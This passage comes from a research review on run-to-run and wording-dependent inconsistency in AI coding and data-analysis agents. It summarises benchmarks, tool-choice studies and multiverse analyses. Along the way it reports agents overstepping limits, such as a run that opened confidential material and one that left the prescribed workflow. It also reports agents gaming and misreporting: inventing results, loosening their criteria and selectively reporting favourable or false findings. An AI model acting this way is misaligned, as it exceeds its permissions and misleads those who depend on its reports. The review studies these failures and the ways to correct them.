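Richter and Papadakis avoided this problem by comparing vague and original descriptions of the same programming exercises. They used three rewritten versions of each of the 378 MBPP exercises: one ambiguous, one with a requirement missing and one with contradictory requirements. They also used vague versions of 164 short Python tasks from HumanEval and 182 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote up to 25 programs per description at a temperature of 0.8.

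Vague descriptions led to more disagreement on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, inconsistency (the chance that two programs give different outputs on a random test input) rose to 2.79 times its level on the original descriptions. But on 50.3% to 73.0% of the vague MBPP exercises, depending on the model and the kind of vagueness, all ten programs behaved identically on every test input. With 25 programs, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%.

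Both results can hold because inconsistency is averaged over all exercises, so a minority of them can raise it a great deal. For example, with the original descriptions, the programs might disagree on ten of 100 exercises, each time on half of the inputs, for an average inconsistency of 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%. With vague descriptions, they might disagree on forty exercises, each time on 35% of the inputs, for an average of 0.40 × 0.35 = 14%. Average inconsistency would then be 2.8 times as high, even though the programs still agree on every input in sixty exercises.

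The real figures follow the same pattern. On the ambiguous MBPP exercises, Claude's average inconsistency with ten programs was 15.8%, and all ten agreed on 59.8% of the exercises. Those exercises add nothing to the average, so on the remaining 40.2% two programs must have disagreed, on average, on about 39% of inputs (0.158/0.402). Given a vague description, the model seems either to keep to one reading or to switch between readings that differ substantially. Someone who samples a few programs to check whether a description is vague will notice only when the model switches, and Richter and Papadakis found that when the programs for a vague description all agreed, they often agreed on a wrong answer.

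Results differed on the other two benchmarks. On the vague HumanEval exercises, all ten programs agreed 76% to 90% of the time, probably because the descriptions include sample inputs and outputs that settle much of what the wording leaves open. On LiveCodeBench, they agreed only 45% to 53% of the time. Vague wording lowered the share of correct first attempts there by less than three percentage points, so much of the disagreement presumably comes from the difficulty of the problems and would also appear with complete descriptions.

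The rates of full agreement may be too high because the samples don't look independent. With independent samples, the exercises most prone to variation tend to lose full agreement early, so each additional program should break agreement on fewer exercises than the last. For Claude on the ambiguous exercises, full agreement fell from 100% with one program to 86.5% with five, a loss of 3.4 points per added program, and then to 59.8% with ten, a loss of 5.3 points per added program. Qwen3's losses show a similar acceleration later on, with full agreement falling from 73.0% with ten programs to 23.8% with 25. This pattern would appear if a provider's servers sometimes returned stored responses despite the precautions against it. If that is the cause, the models settle on a single reading less often than the ten-program figures suggest.

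### Missing information in longer tasks

Most agents take many steps, unlike a model writing a short function. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues tested agents on simulated office tasks that required browsing, editing files and using other programs. Agents seldom completed these tasks even with full instructions, so the researchers kept only the 13 of 33 tasks on which three reference models passed at least half of the checkpoints on average. They deleted one or two pieces of information at a time from the instructions, favouring pieces that seemed essential and hard to guess, and ran agents on the resulting 233 instructions.

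| Class | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 146 | 63% |
| Divergent | 54 | 23% |
| Benign | 15 | 6% |
| New task | 18 | 8% |

The counts from Pu and colleagues put the share of instructions with differing runs between 23% and 86%. The range is wide because the outcome-critical label doesn't record whether the runs agreed. The lower figure includes only the divergent instructions, and the upper one assumes that runs also differed on every outcome-critical instruction. The full set of 233 is a better guide to frequency than the benchmark the team later released, which they selected to have a more even mix of classes. Even the full set overrepresents damaging gaps, since the researchers went looking for them.

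AM-Bench compares underspecified versions of each task with a complete one and repeats every version under identical conditions. Huang and colleagues adapted 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20 from Harness-Bench, two existing benchmarks. The tasks include repairing software, scheduling meetings and producing reports. Each has one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the restrictions are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete version is an instruction to report the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous-goal version is an instruction to "pick a suitable summary" of the file, and the missing-goal version gives only the file's location. Each of five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent met the complete version's goal and respected its restrictions.

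The contrast between complete and underspecified instructions was largest in the Codex harness. Averaged over the five models, at least one of three runs succeeded in 86.7% of groups with complete instructions, and all three succeeded in 75.4%. With underspecified instructions, the figures were 36.1% and 9.7%. So when Codex succeeded at least once, it succeeded all three times in 87% of cases with complete instructions but in only 27% with underspecified ones.

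However, most of the fall comes from agents failing more often rather than from runs disagreeing. The table shows this with the combined results for all models and harnesses. "Mixed" means one or two of the three runs succeeded.

| Instruction | At least one success | Three successes | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.0% | 67.0% | 18.0% |
| Ambiguous goal | 39.7% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
| Missing goal | 23.8% | 3.4% | 20.4% |
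| Ambiguous context | 42.9% | 14.2% | 28.7% |
| Missing context | 34.3% | 7.2% | 27.1% |
| Ambiguous restrictions | 43.3% | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Missing restrictions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the six underspecified versions, 20.8% of groups had mixed results, slightly more than the 18.0% with complete instructions. The missing-restrictions version lowers this average because all its runs failed, judged by a standard the agent hadn't seen. Without that version, the average is 25.0%. The effect also depends on the harness. With the same version excluded, the mixed share rose from 11.3% to 31.7% in Codex and from 20.0% to 26.8% in OpenClaw, but stayed almost the same in NanoBot and NullClaw. Codex had been the most consistent of the four with complete instructions, so it had the most room to become less consistent.

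Repeated runs gave more mixed results when the goal or context was ambiguous than when it was missing, probably because an agent with two plausible readings sometimes picks the intended one, while an agent with no information about the goal nearly always fails. A reliable failure may be better for the requester, because it shows up on the first try.

### Agreement on success and agreement on the choice

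In its repeat figures, AM-Bench counts three failed runs as consistent even if each filled the gap in the instruction differently. Different choices could therefore have increased much more than mixed results, which rose only slightly.

Runs can also have mixed results when they fill the gap in the same way. Huang and colleagues stopped every run after five minutes, a limit that 4% to 10% of runs reached, depending on the version. Agents that asked for clarification got no reply, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as a failure even if its next step would have been right. In one log-analysis task, a GPT-5.6 Sol run passed the checks on its report but failed overall because it skipped a required call that lists the available tools and used a preview dashboard outside the prescribed workflow.

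Conversely, some runs of the same task produced identical output despite making different choices. When the restrictions were ambiguous, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced byte-identical reports in all three of its NanoBot runs, but in one of them it also opened confidential material.

For one pairing, GLM-5.3 in Codex, Huang and colleagues recorded which tools the agent called, which comes closer to showing how it filled the gaps. On the 27 tasks with complete records, the agent used a tool that served some other goal in 4.9% of runs with complete instructions and 72.8% of runs with an ambiguous goal. When the goal was ambiguous, it evidently tried or at least explored other readings in most runs. Because these rates are pooled, they don't show whether three runs of the same task explored the same reading. Of the studies that introduce gaps on purpose, only Richter and Papadakis's sorts repeated outputs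 by what they do, and it covers single programs, with no files to delete or other people's records to open.

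## Does rewording the request change what the agent chooses?

Rewording a request can change what an agent chooses. For some requests, an agent makes the same choice on nearly every run with one wording, and a different choice almost as consistently with another. It is less clear how often this happens, because researchers who reword a prompt often change its meaning too.

### Three kinds of rewording

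A paraphrase changes a request's wording but keeps its meaning. "Clean up the old log files" and "Tidy up the log files that are old" both leave open how old a file must be and whether to delete or archive it. If an agent usually deletes the files after reading one version and archives them after reading the other, the wording alone caused the difference.

Changing the surrounding instructions can change what the agent chooses, even if the request stays the same. Suppose the agent's developer adds a line asking for shorter reports. The line has nothing to do with log files, but it can still affect what the agent does with them, because the model computes its token probabilities from the whole text.

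When different people describe the same need, their requests usually differ in content as well as wording. One administrator writes "free up some space, the logs are enormous", and another writes "get rid of any logs we no longer have to keep". Both want old logs gone, but the second request hints at a rule about how long to keep them, so an agent has good reason to treat the two differently.

One run of each version is weak evidence that any kind of rewording changed the agent's choice. In the log-file example, the agent deleted the files in 70% of runs and archived them in 30%, so two runs of the same wording would use different methods 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). To detect an effect of wording, a researcher needs to run each version several times and compare how often runs agree within a wording and between wordings. If the wording makes no difference, the two rates should be about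 equal. If ten runs of one version all delete the files and ten runs of another all archive them, agreement is 100% within each version and zero between them.

### Paraphrases of questions with a right answer

Sadrieh (2026) studied true paraphrases in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam. The thesis covers four models from two families on standard language tasks. Each task has several templates, which word the same instruction differently and have a slot for the example.

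No template was reliably better than the others, and a given wording was rarely the best or worst across all examples. The interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples, meaning that a wording that helped with one example hurt with another. This share exceeded 70% on two tasks, which tested whether a statement follows from a text and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. As with differences between repeated runs, an average score hides much of this variability because the effects partly cancel.

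Changing a prompt's wording or formatting can also have a large effect on the average score. Sadrieh reviews earlier work in which Sclar and colleagues found differences of up to 76 accuracy points between prompts that varied only in formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst wordings for the 2023 model Llama-2-70B-chat. Its scores varied slightly more across wordings than those of a version one-tenth its size.

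One possible reason is that models represent prompts partly by their vocabulary. Aissi and colleagues found that prompts with similar words had similar internal representations, even where prompts with similar meanings did not. Training on many paraphrases at once helps less than one might expect, because the paraphrases produce conflicting adjustments to the model. For 57% of the parameters in training, at least two wordings produced opposite adjustments, and averaging the adjustments cancelled about a fifth of their size. Two methods that resolve these conflicts before updating the model nearly halved the variance on individual examples with little loss of accuracy, at least when training adjusted all of the model's parameters.

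Sensitivity to paraphrase therefore seems to be partly trainable, unlike the uncertainty that comes from what a user left unsaid. But these tasks are fully specified and have right answers, so a rewording that changes the answer makes the model more or less accurate. When an instruction leaves a gap, rewording it may move the agent from one acceptable choice to another.

### Changing the other instructions

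Yang and colleagues studied gaps in instructions and changed the instructions around them. They chose three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and drew up 20 requirements for each. To find candidates, they had GPT-4o extract requirements from prompts already in use, propose ways each task could go wrong, and examine the mistakes of smaller models. Three people then reviewed the list, and a requirement stayed if at least one of them considered it important. The final 60 are therefore requirements a developer might plausibly have, rather than the known wishes of a particular developer.

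Each prompt stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements. The 10 were consecutive in a list that wrapped around at the end, so every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A Python script or a language model checked the outputs against all 20 requirements, including the 10 the prompt left out. On a sample, human checkers agreed with the language model's verdicts 95.6% of the time. The tested models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, all from 2024 or early 2025.

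When a prompt omitted a requirement, the share of outputs that satisfied it fell by 22.6% on average and by as much as 93.1%. Models still met 41.1% of unstated requirements at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Whether an unstated requirement was met also depended on the model and prompt. For 65% of the requirements, at least one combination of model and prompt reached the 98% level without being instructed to.

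The rate at which models satisfied an unstated requirement had an average standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. For example, models that meet an unstated requirement 70% of the time on average might meet it 61% of the time under one prompt and 79% under another. Some of this variation could come from conflicts between requirements, since a prompt that demands brevity discourages anything that takes up space. When Yang and colleagues controlled for conflicts, the standard deviation was 7.9 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones, so conflicts apparently explain most of the variation in stated requirements but little of the variation in unstated ones.

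The tenfold difference probably overstates how much more sensitive the unstated requirements are. Models meet stated requirements more often, and a rate near 100% has little room to vary. Each task also had only 100 test examples, so if a rate rests on one output per example, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points. Removing that much from 7.9 points still leaves about 6 (√(7.9² − 5²)), so the other instructions do seem to matter.

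These results suggest that a developer who adds a line about tone may also change how often travellers hear about visas, and probably won't think to check. Stating all 20 requirements would fix this, but models follow long lists of instructions less well. The results aren't evidence about paraphrase, because the prompts had different content, and they cover single responses rather than a series of actions.

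### Five ways to ask Claude Code for a tool

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) comes closer to testing paraphrases of an underspecified request. Ong and Vikati gave Claude Code open-ended requests such as "add user authentication" and "i need a database, what should i use". No request named a tool, so the agent had to pick one or write the feature itself. The 100 requests covered 20 categories, with five wordings each. Three Claude models each answered every request three times in each small starter project it suited, up to four projects per request. The researchers restored the project's files between requests.

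Separate instances of Claude Code identified a main choice in 2,073 of the 2,430 responses. In another 136, the agent asked a clarifying question.

Ong and Vikati report an average stability of 76% across wordings. They also report that three runs of the same request, with the same model and project, all produced the same choice 73% of the time, and that two of the three matched another 25% of the time. The 76% and 73% figures measure different things. Ong and Vikati don't give a formula for stability, but they sort the categories into bands of five fifths, four fifths, three fifths, and two fifths or less, which suggests that stability is the share of the five wordings that lead to the category's usual tool. If so, the published bands average at most 74%, so the calculation must differ somewhat in the lowest band, which is also labeled "≤50%".

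The two figures are easier to compare as pairwise agreement. Two runs of the same request matched about 81% of the time (73% plus a third of 25%). For wordings, a stability of four fifths means that only six of the ten possible pairs lead to the same tool. Applying this conversion to every band gives an agreement of 54% to 60% between two wordings. This rough estimate implies that rewording a request changes the choice considerably more often than rerunning it.

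The categories differ in which kind of variation they show:

| Category | Wordings that lead to the usual choice | Requests on which all three runs agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | 5 of 5 | 93% |
| Package manager | 3 of 5 | 93% |
| User login | 5 of 5 | 60% |
| Feature flags | 4 of 5 | 53% |
| Real-time updates | 2 of 5 or fewer | 40% |

The effect of wording is clearest for package managers, the programs that download the code libraries a project needs. Claude Code nearly always repeated its choice when given the same request again, but two of the five wordings led to a different choice. In two of the projects, each of the three models picked the package manager pnpm in exactly 60% of responses, as would happen if three wordings always led to pnpm and two never did. Someone who tested only one wording, however many times, would conclude that the agent had a firm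 preference.

User login shows the reverse pattern. The most common choice is the same for all five wordings, but runs often disagree. This is probably because the stability figure is based on the most common choice across all projects, models and runs combined, which can stay the same for every wording even when many individual runs differ from it.

The five wordings aren't always paraphrases. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a July 2026 follow-up, put the same requests to the newer model Claude Fable 5. When asked which feature flag *service* to use (feature flags turn parts of a program on or off for chosen users), the model named PostHog all nine times. But across all five wordings, it wrote its own system in 71% of its recorded choices. Asking for a service nearly rules out a homemade solution, so the agent was right to answer differently. A related model, Opus 4.8, divided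 its nine answers to the same question among three services.

Another request in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) goes beyond paraphrase by adding a preference for speed. It asks which program should run the project's JavaScript code and whether there is "something faster than what we have". The study also records the choice as "custom" whenever the agent writes code, whatever products it mentions. An instruction to build something and a question about what to use can therefore get different labels even if the agent would favour the same tool in both cases.

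Errors in labeling the agent's choices add further variation. In a check of 50 responses from the February study, the automatic labels were right about 85% of the time. If the errors were independent, three identical choices would be labeled identically only 61% of the time (0.85³). The observed 73% is higher, so the errors must be partly systematic, but they could still account for much of the apparent disagreement between runs. For the Codex comparison, Ong reviewed all 1,470 responses by hand and corrected 224 of the automatic labels, again about 15%.

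These experiments leave it uncertain whether paraphrasing alone changes an agent's choices. Sadrieh keeps the meaning fixed but uses fully specified tasks, while the experiments on coding agents use underspecified requests but sometimes change the meaning when rewording them.

### Does the project matter more than the wording?

Ong and Vikati conclude that the project affects Claude Code's choices more than the wording does. The agent's choice of hosting company, for example, varied by project. It recommended Vercel in every recorded response for the two JavaScript web applications and Railway in 82% of recorded responses for the Python project. In the follow-up with Fable 5, the most common choice differed between projects in 13 of 20 categories.

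The conclusion is plausible, but the study doesn't measure how much of the total variation comes from project, wording, model and chance. Some of the differences between projects were also unavoidable. A tool written for JavaScript is no use in a Python project, and recommending the web framework FastAPI for a project already built on it involves little choice.

Email is a better example, because several solutions would work in either language. Fable 5 chose the email company Resend in 86% of responses for one JavaScript project, but it wrote its own email code in 60% of responses for the Python project, whose server can send mail directly. The agent used information about the project to settle a point the request left open, as a competent programmer would. Changing package managers because the request was reworded would be harder to justify, so the two kinds of variation shouldn't count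 equally as inconsistency.

What gets chosen also depends on the agent. Ong gave identical requests to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in five projects, and the two agents' most common choices matched in seven of 12 categories. In six of those seven, both agents most often wrote their own solution instead of recommending a product.

Amplifying, which published all three comparisons, has a commercial interest in the results. It offers private benchmarks to companies that want coding agents to pick their products. Those companies have more reason to buy if agents' habits determine which products developers use and are stable enough to influence. The firm has put the February study's requests, responses and analysis code online, so other researchers can recalculate the stability figure.

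### How finely to describe a choice

Measured consistency in product recommendations depends on how detailed the comparison is. In late 2025, the marketing software company SparkToro and Gumshoe, a start-up that tracks how AI tools mention brands, had volunteers ask ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search for recommendations. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, the volunteers ran 12 prompts 60 to 100 times on each platform, for a total of 2,961 runs. ChatGPT and Google's AI search repeated the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and in the same order less than 0.1% of the time.

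The volunteers used their own accounts and normal settings, so these weren't strictly repeated runs, and differences in location or saved preferences may have affected the answers. The number of possible answers also mattered. SparkToro co-founder Rand Fishkin explains in the company's *Office Hours* (2026) that the tools named only nine different Volvo dealerships around Los Angeles but more than 200 science fiction novels, and that lists of dealerships repeated far more often.

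In another part of the experiment, 142 people each wrote their own request for the same thing, headphones for a relative who travels. The requests had an average semantic similarity of 0.081, on a scale where texts with nearly the same meaning usually score close to 1. Yet Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 responses.

Some brands can appear in most answers even if the full list rarely repeats. Suppose each of four leading brands appears in two thirds of answers and each of six lesser-known ones in a fifth, all independently. Two answers match on whether they include a given leading brand 5/9 of the time, and on a given lesser-known brand 68% of the time. They match on all ten only (5/9)⁴ × 0.68⁶ ≈ 0.9% of the time. The answers therefore look fairly consistent when checked for a single brand, such as Sony, but almost random when compared as whole lists.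 Even these lists simplify the answers, because the researchers counted different models from one manufacturer as the same brand.

SparkToro's *Why Everyone Prompts AI Differently (Even When They Want the Same Thing)* interprets the recurring brands as a sign that AI models recognise what people want even when they word it differently. But the four brands are among the best known, so they might recur even if the details of each request had little effect on the answers. The same article describes eight mothers who asked about basketball leagues for their children. One wanted a nurturing environment where her son would learn skills for long-term growth, another gave only an age range and a postal code, and the author asked for leagues that were "not competitive". An assistant that recommended the same league to all of them would be consistent across wordings but might disappoint several families.

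Both companies behind the experiment sell products that its conclusions support. Gumshoe sells tracking that counts how often a brand appears over many prompts and runs, a method the results support. SparkToro sells audience research and cites the variety of people's requests as a reason to do more of it. Fishkin disclosed the partnership and had expected to find tracking pointless. The team published its data, though without peer review.

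Whether a coding agent appears to have a clear preference also depends on how broadly its choices are described. In the Fable 5 results, the agent wrote its own code for user login 64% of the time, but the most common single design, which keeps the login data in the user's browser, accounted for only 20%.

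## Do the different choices change the result? The case of data analysis

An agent's choices can reverse a result. Data analysis is useful for studying this because a dataset and a hypothesis leave many reasonable choices open, such as which records to exclude, and each set of choices produces a number that researchers can compare with the others. In some analyses, a single choice explains nearly all the differences between runs. On at least one question, though, agents used very different methods and still mostly reached the same conclusion.

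### From human teams to AI agents

Human analysts disagree too. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) builds on a 2018 study in which Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same soccer data and asked whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not, so two teams picked at random would disagree 44% of the time. Bertran and colleagues attribute such disagreements to many reasonable decisions adding up, rather than to mistakes or lack of expertise.

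The researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and decided how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. Fixing the quantity made the estimates comparable, since otherwise one agent might report a risk difference and another an odds ratio. The three hypotheses concerned the red cards, the effect of AI assistance on programmers' speed, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology.

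Four models, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba, analyzed the data under five personas, which are descriptions in the prompt of the attitude the analyst should take. One persona was neutral, one was skeptical of the hypothesis and one was confident in it. The other two included instructions to search for supporting results, in one case by almost any means. Another AI agent audited the 4,946 runs for problems such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity, and 3,303 passed.

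On the television question, estimates from the valid runs ranged from negative to positive. Only the random variation in this range is run-to-run inconsistency. The rest comes from changing the model or the persona, and changing the persona changes the instruction. The share of runs that judged the hypothesis supported was higher under the most insistent persona than under the doubting one, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. Most of this difference came from telling the agent to search for support, since results under the believing and doubting personas differed only modestly.

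The audit rejected 57% of runs under the most insistent persona and 23% under the neutral one, so it removed some of the more aggressive analyses, but much of their effect remained. Bertran and colleagues mainly compare models and personas, so studies that gave many agents identical instructions provide better evidence about repeated runs of one model.

### One choice can explain most of the differences

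In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same instructions and ten years of trading data for an S&P 500 index fund. A hundred agents used Sonnet 4.6 and fifty used Opus 4.6. Each agent estimated the yearly change in six properties of the market and chose its own way of measuring them.

The table below shows the most influential choice for each property and how much of the variance between agents it explains. Each range is the width of the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points per year. The last column gives the narrowest and widest ranges among agents that made the same choice.

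| Property | Most influential choice | Variance explained | Range, all agents | Range, same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | dollars or shares | 95% | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 |
| Quoted bid-ask spread | logarithms or plain values | 88% | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 |
| Price impact of trades | type of measure | 62% | 10.34 | 1.35–2.59 |
| Volatility | logarithms or plain values | 21% | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 |
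| Market efficiency | absolute or signed values | 17% | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 |
| Realized bid-ask spread | how to weight trades | 14% | 5.28 | 1.26–3.26 |

(For price impact, the last column leaves out six agents that used an unusual measure and had a range of 6.98.)

Trading volume is the clearest case. Agents that measured it in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both answers can be right, because the fund's share price rose over the period, so the same amount of money bought fewer shares. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so someone reading any one report would have had no statistical reason to doubt the direction of the trend.

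Some of this disagreement came from differences between the two models, but Sonnet agents also disagreed with each other. Sixty agents counted shares and only 50 agents used Opus, so at least 10 Sonnet agents counted shares. At least 40 other Sonnet agents did not. Two Sonnet agents picked at random therefore measured volume differently at least 18% of the time, despite having the same model and instructions.

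Market efficiency is an even more direct example. All the Opus agents used the variance ratio, while 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures how far one price movement predicts the next. Some of those Sonnet agents kept the sign of the autocorrelation and others took its absolute value. The median estimate was −0.6% a year for the first group and +1.6% for the second, so runs of the same model that chose the same broad measure still produced estimates with opposite signs.

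These results imply that stating one decision in the instruction may remove most of the disagreement. A request for volume "in dollars" would probably bring the volume estimates close together. The variance figures understate how often this would work, because variance gives extra weight to a few extreme estimates. For volatility, the choice between logarithms and plain values explains only 21% of the variance, yet estimates from agents that made the same choice had a range of at most 0.12, compared with 0.54 overall. On market efficiency, however, agents that made the same choice could disagree as much as the whole group.

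Gao and Xiao grouped the agents by choices the agents had made themselves, which is weaker evidence than assigning the choices would have been. A check with another company's models came closer to showing what happens when nearly all agents make the same choice, because 34 of the 35 Codex agents counted shares. The range for volume among all 35 was 1.69, far below the 10.69 for the Claude agents but still several times the range among Claude agents that made the same choice.

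### Finding the choice that matters

The person writing the request can remove the disagreement only if they know which decision to state. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used agents to list the defensible alternatives in 324 finance papers and then estimate combinations of the most consequential ones. The median paper involved 26 choices. By a strict definition, a single choice decided the result in 50 of the 306 papers (16%) that claimed an effect in a particular direction. The definition required the claim to hold in at least half of the combinations under one option and in no more than a tenth under another.

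The most influential choice was most often how to define the outcome. Authors did not discuss 42% of the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the authors' claims. These figures measure how sensitive published results are to method, not how often repeated runs of an agent would make different choices. But they suggest that an expert can leave out the most important decision without noticing.

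Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they judged best. The agents still varied on details that the description had left out, but their estimates clustered around the team's own, so the missing details made little difference in that analysis.

The choices mattered more in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), which had Claude Code and Codex reproduce 72 published coefficients from a study of immigration and support for social policy. With only a description of the methods, Claude Code matched the direction and statistical significance of 69% of the coefficients and Codex matched 78%, but they almost never produced the exact figures. The original study and its supplement didn't explain four decisions about the sample, including how to treat a code meaning "no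 answer" in the income data. Agents filled these gaps differently from run to run, which changed the number of respondents by up to about 1,000. With the original code, both agents reproduced essentially every figure.

An agent can also guess the missing decision correctly. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) studied agents that reproduce social-science results. It found that the same ambiguity in a paper led some agents to results that differed from the original, while others happened to make the same assumption as the original researchers. An exact match is therefore weak evidence that a paper's description is complete.

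### Different methods, mostly the same verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues also asked the agents to design their own tests of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code, using Opus 4.7, and Codex, using GPT-5.5, each completed 20 runs with the same neutral prompt. Methods varied widely. One Claude Code run produced 14 estimates and another produced 107, while Codex runs produced between 2 and 58. Half of the Claude Code runs restricted at least some of their analysis to the 13 countries in the original study.

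The conclusions varied much less. Claude Code judged the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20, so two runs picked at random would reach different verdicts 19% of the time with Claude Code and 27% with Codex. In an earlier study, 72 human teams tested the same hypothesis on the same survey data and 8 judged it supported, so two teams picked at random would disagree 20% of the time. In this case, repeated runs of one agent disagreed about as often as separate groups of researchers.

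The verdicts probably agreed because most choices produced estimates that could not be distinguished from zero. The 95% confidence interval included zero for 77% of Claude Code's estimates and 61% of Codex's. On the trading-volume question, by contrast, the two common choices gave clear results in opposite directions.

Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than chance. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs instead of 2. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates changed little. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, which could be chance. Claude Code's pairwise agreement was the same under both prompts, because an 18 to 2 split produces as many disagreeing pairs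 as a 2 to 18 split.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule for when results would count as support, and both runs that supported the hypothesis were among the nine without one. Under the altered prompt, only eight plans had a rule. But the published counts imply that at least six of those eight runs also supported the hypothesis, so missing rules can't fully explain the reversal. At least three runs loosened their criteria instead, one by counting a p-value of 0.10 as support.

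### What a reader of one report can see

A reader usually gets one report and cannot compare it with the runs that might have happened. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested how well reviewers can spot problems in such a report. They gave Claude Code agents opposing beliefs about four questions, including whether coffee affects health and whether immigration affects support for welfare. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and chose one to report. With 20 agents for each belief on each question, the experiment produced 160 reports.

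The opposing beliefs led to different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data. Even so, another AI agent reviewed the 160 reports and passed 137 (86%). Miao and colleagues also had people with doctoral-level training in statistics review 40 of the reports, three to a report. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of these reports (78%). The reviewers saw a summary about as detailed as a typical publication and looked for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy.

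The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, so the pass rates shouldn't count as precise measures of quality. Miao and colleagues also didn't ask them whether another reasonable choice would have reversed the result, but a reader could seldom tell that from a sound summary of one analysis. Readers face the same difficulty when chance, rather than an assigned belief, determines which analysis an agent reports.

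For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses that had passed review, including some by agents with no assigned belief. About 71% gave a negative estimate, and most of the rest gave a positive one. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval in a single analysis. A confidence interval accounts for chance in who answered the survey but not for the choice of method, which was the larger source of uncertainty here.

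The measure of immigration had the most effect on whether an estimate was positive or negative. Estimates based on the number of immigrants already living in a country were more likely to be negative, and those based on the number arriving were more likely to be positive. But other choices could outweigh this one, so no single choice separated the positive estimates from the negative ones. Stating which measure to use would therefore help less than it would for trading volume.

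Alizadeh and colleagues also gave their agents a belief about immigration, without telling them to look for support for it, and found no clear change in estimates or verdicts. The two studies' findings may differ because Miao's agents had to pick one of 100 analyses after seeing the results, while Alizadeh's submitted all their estimates. In Miao's study, agents with opposing beliefs began with nearly identical results, which diverged over the ten rounds and diverged further when the agents chose what to report.

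### Choices that depend on the data

Agents can produce misleading results even without an assigned belief. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four recent agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A valid test at the usual threshold would give a significant result 5% of the time. The agents reported one 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. This wording encourages agents to search for something striking, so a neutral request might produce fewer false findings.

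Running an agent repeatedly on the same data may not expose this problem. An agent that always reports the analysis with the smallest p-value would look consistent because it would make the same choice every time. Gunsilius and colleagues instead rerun the agent on random subsets of the data and check whether it chooses the same analysis more often when that analysis looks favourable.

They express the result as a selection multiplier. If q is the reported analysis and p its reported p-value,

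λ = P(agent chooses q | p-value of q ≤ p) / P(agent chooses q).

When there is no effect, a valid test gives a p-value of p or less with probability p, provided the analysis was fixed in advance. If an agent chose the analysis, and was λ times as likely to choose it when it looked favourable, then by Bayes' rule the probability is λp, so λp is the corrected p-value. In an analysis of immigration data, GPT-6-Luna had a λ of 2.42, even though it explicitly tried to restrain its search. At that value, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07, which is no longer significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

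Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to one analysis on data from a well-known study of the minimum wage. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. It requires many extra runs and assumes that the agent's way of choosing settles into a stable pattern as the dataset grows.

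### When variation is useful

Variation between runs is useful when every choice is defensible and the requester has no reason to prefer one. For the immigration question, nobody can say in general whether the right measure is the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving. A spread of estimates then shows how much the answer depends on the method. A single report omits this information, as does a majority vote that keeps only the most common conclusion.

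Miao and colleagues turn the spread into a number they call the m-value. With the data held fixed, T is the result of an analysis drawn from a collection of acceptable ones, and t₀ is the reported result:

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}.

If 15 of 1,000 acceptable analyses give a result as low as the reported one or lower, the m-value is 0.03. A small m-value means that few other reasonable analyses would give such an extreme result, even if the reported result is highly significant. In the earlier immigration study, 13.5% of the results reported by human teams had an m-value below 0.05. Only about 5% would have if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' collection.

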